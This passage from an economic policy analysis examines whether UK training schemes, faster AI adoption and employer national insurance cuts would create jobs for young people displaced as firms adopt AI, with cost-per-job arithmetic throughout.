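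Training has a similar limit. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs, training all of them may change who is hired, but 40 will still have no job. Training creates jobs only when companies have vacancies they can't fill, or when it makes beginners valuable enough to be worth hiring. The second effect could be large. In the earlier example, a junior cost the company £15,000 a year while learning. Cutting that loss to £10,000 would raise the junior's value to the company from £25,000 to £37,500, though a short online course probably won't reduce the loss that much.

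Employers may well need more skilled people. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), published by the Learning and Work Institute, a research charity, argues that British workers do not yet have the skills to make full use of AI. It puts the possible productivity gain at up to £80 billion by 2035. But higher productivity doesn't guarantee jobs.

It also matters which jobs people are trained for. Kendall announced TechLocal to help people into entry-level technology roles. The review published that day reported that the number of 16 to 24-year-olds working in computer programming had fallen by 44% in a year. The review warned against blaming AI for this, but whatever the cause, TechLocal was preparing people for work in which employers had recently shed many of their youngest staff. Hospitality accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, and AI courses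 do little to help people find bar work.

The guaranteed apprenticeships are a better fit because they come with a job. So are the AI placements that the government was developing under its Jobs Guarantee. But an employer may give a subsidised or guaranteed place to one young person instead of hiring another. The apprenticeships were also starting small, with companies in towns such as Blackpool and Wigan.

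The Early Careers Jobs Alliance addresses the problem more directly than the other measures, because its task is to work out what beginners can usefully do once AI handles the routine work. Its initial funding was about a tenth of the money set aside for AI adoption, and Western did not mention it in either of his November answers about entry-level jobs.

### Faster adoption or cheaper hiring

Ministers would reply that growth creates more jobs than any of these schemes. Kendall argued that the countries that used past technologies most widely gained the most from them, and she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

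The survey's American results partly support this argument, but its British results count against it. If more British companies adopt AI and respond as those in the survey did, adoption will add to job losses, at least at first. The government's case therefore depends on strong demand or new jobs elsewhere, and faster growth in 2026 had not yet revived hiring.

Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, warned in September that AI could eliminate jobs faster than new ones appeared. This would reduce tax revenue just as more people needed benefits, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). If Jones is right, the government would have less money for retraining when it needed that money most.

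In August a business lobby group urged Healey to cut employers' national insurance to help young people into work (Alencar (2026), *Top business group urges Healey to cut NICs to ‘solve Neets crisis’*). The skills minister, Jacqui Smith, denied that tax rises were the main cause of youth unemployment (Alencar (2026), *Minister denies Labour's tax hikes behind youth unemployment*). But shortly before the October Budget, Healey was looking at ways to reduce the cost of hiring young people who were out of work and education (Alencar (2026), *Healey looks to lower business costs of hiring Neets*).

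The CBI asked Healey to raise the earnings level at which employers start paying national insurance from £5,000 to £6,000, which it said would create 41,000 jobs (Young, 2026, *CBI urges national insurance cut to create 41,000 youth jobs*). At a rate of 15%, the change would save an employer at most £150 a year per worker, and nothing on staff under 21, who are exempt.

Most of the tax cut would go to employers for staff they already have. If employers saved £150 on each of Britain's 30.2 million employees, the government would lose about £4.5 billion a year. The true figure would be lower, because employers owe no national insurance on some low-paid workers, and some employers pay none at all. Even at half that amount, each of the 41,000 jobs would cost about £55,000 a year in lost tax. A tax cut limited to newly hired young people could cost much less per job.

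A saving of £150 would also do little to change a company's choice between a worker and AI. In the earlier example, a full-time minimum-wage worker cost £26,631 a year and the AI alternative £26,000, so the company would still leave the post empty. For a graduate on £30,000, the saving would be about 0.4% of the cost of employing them.
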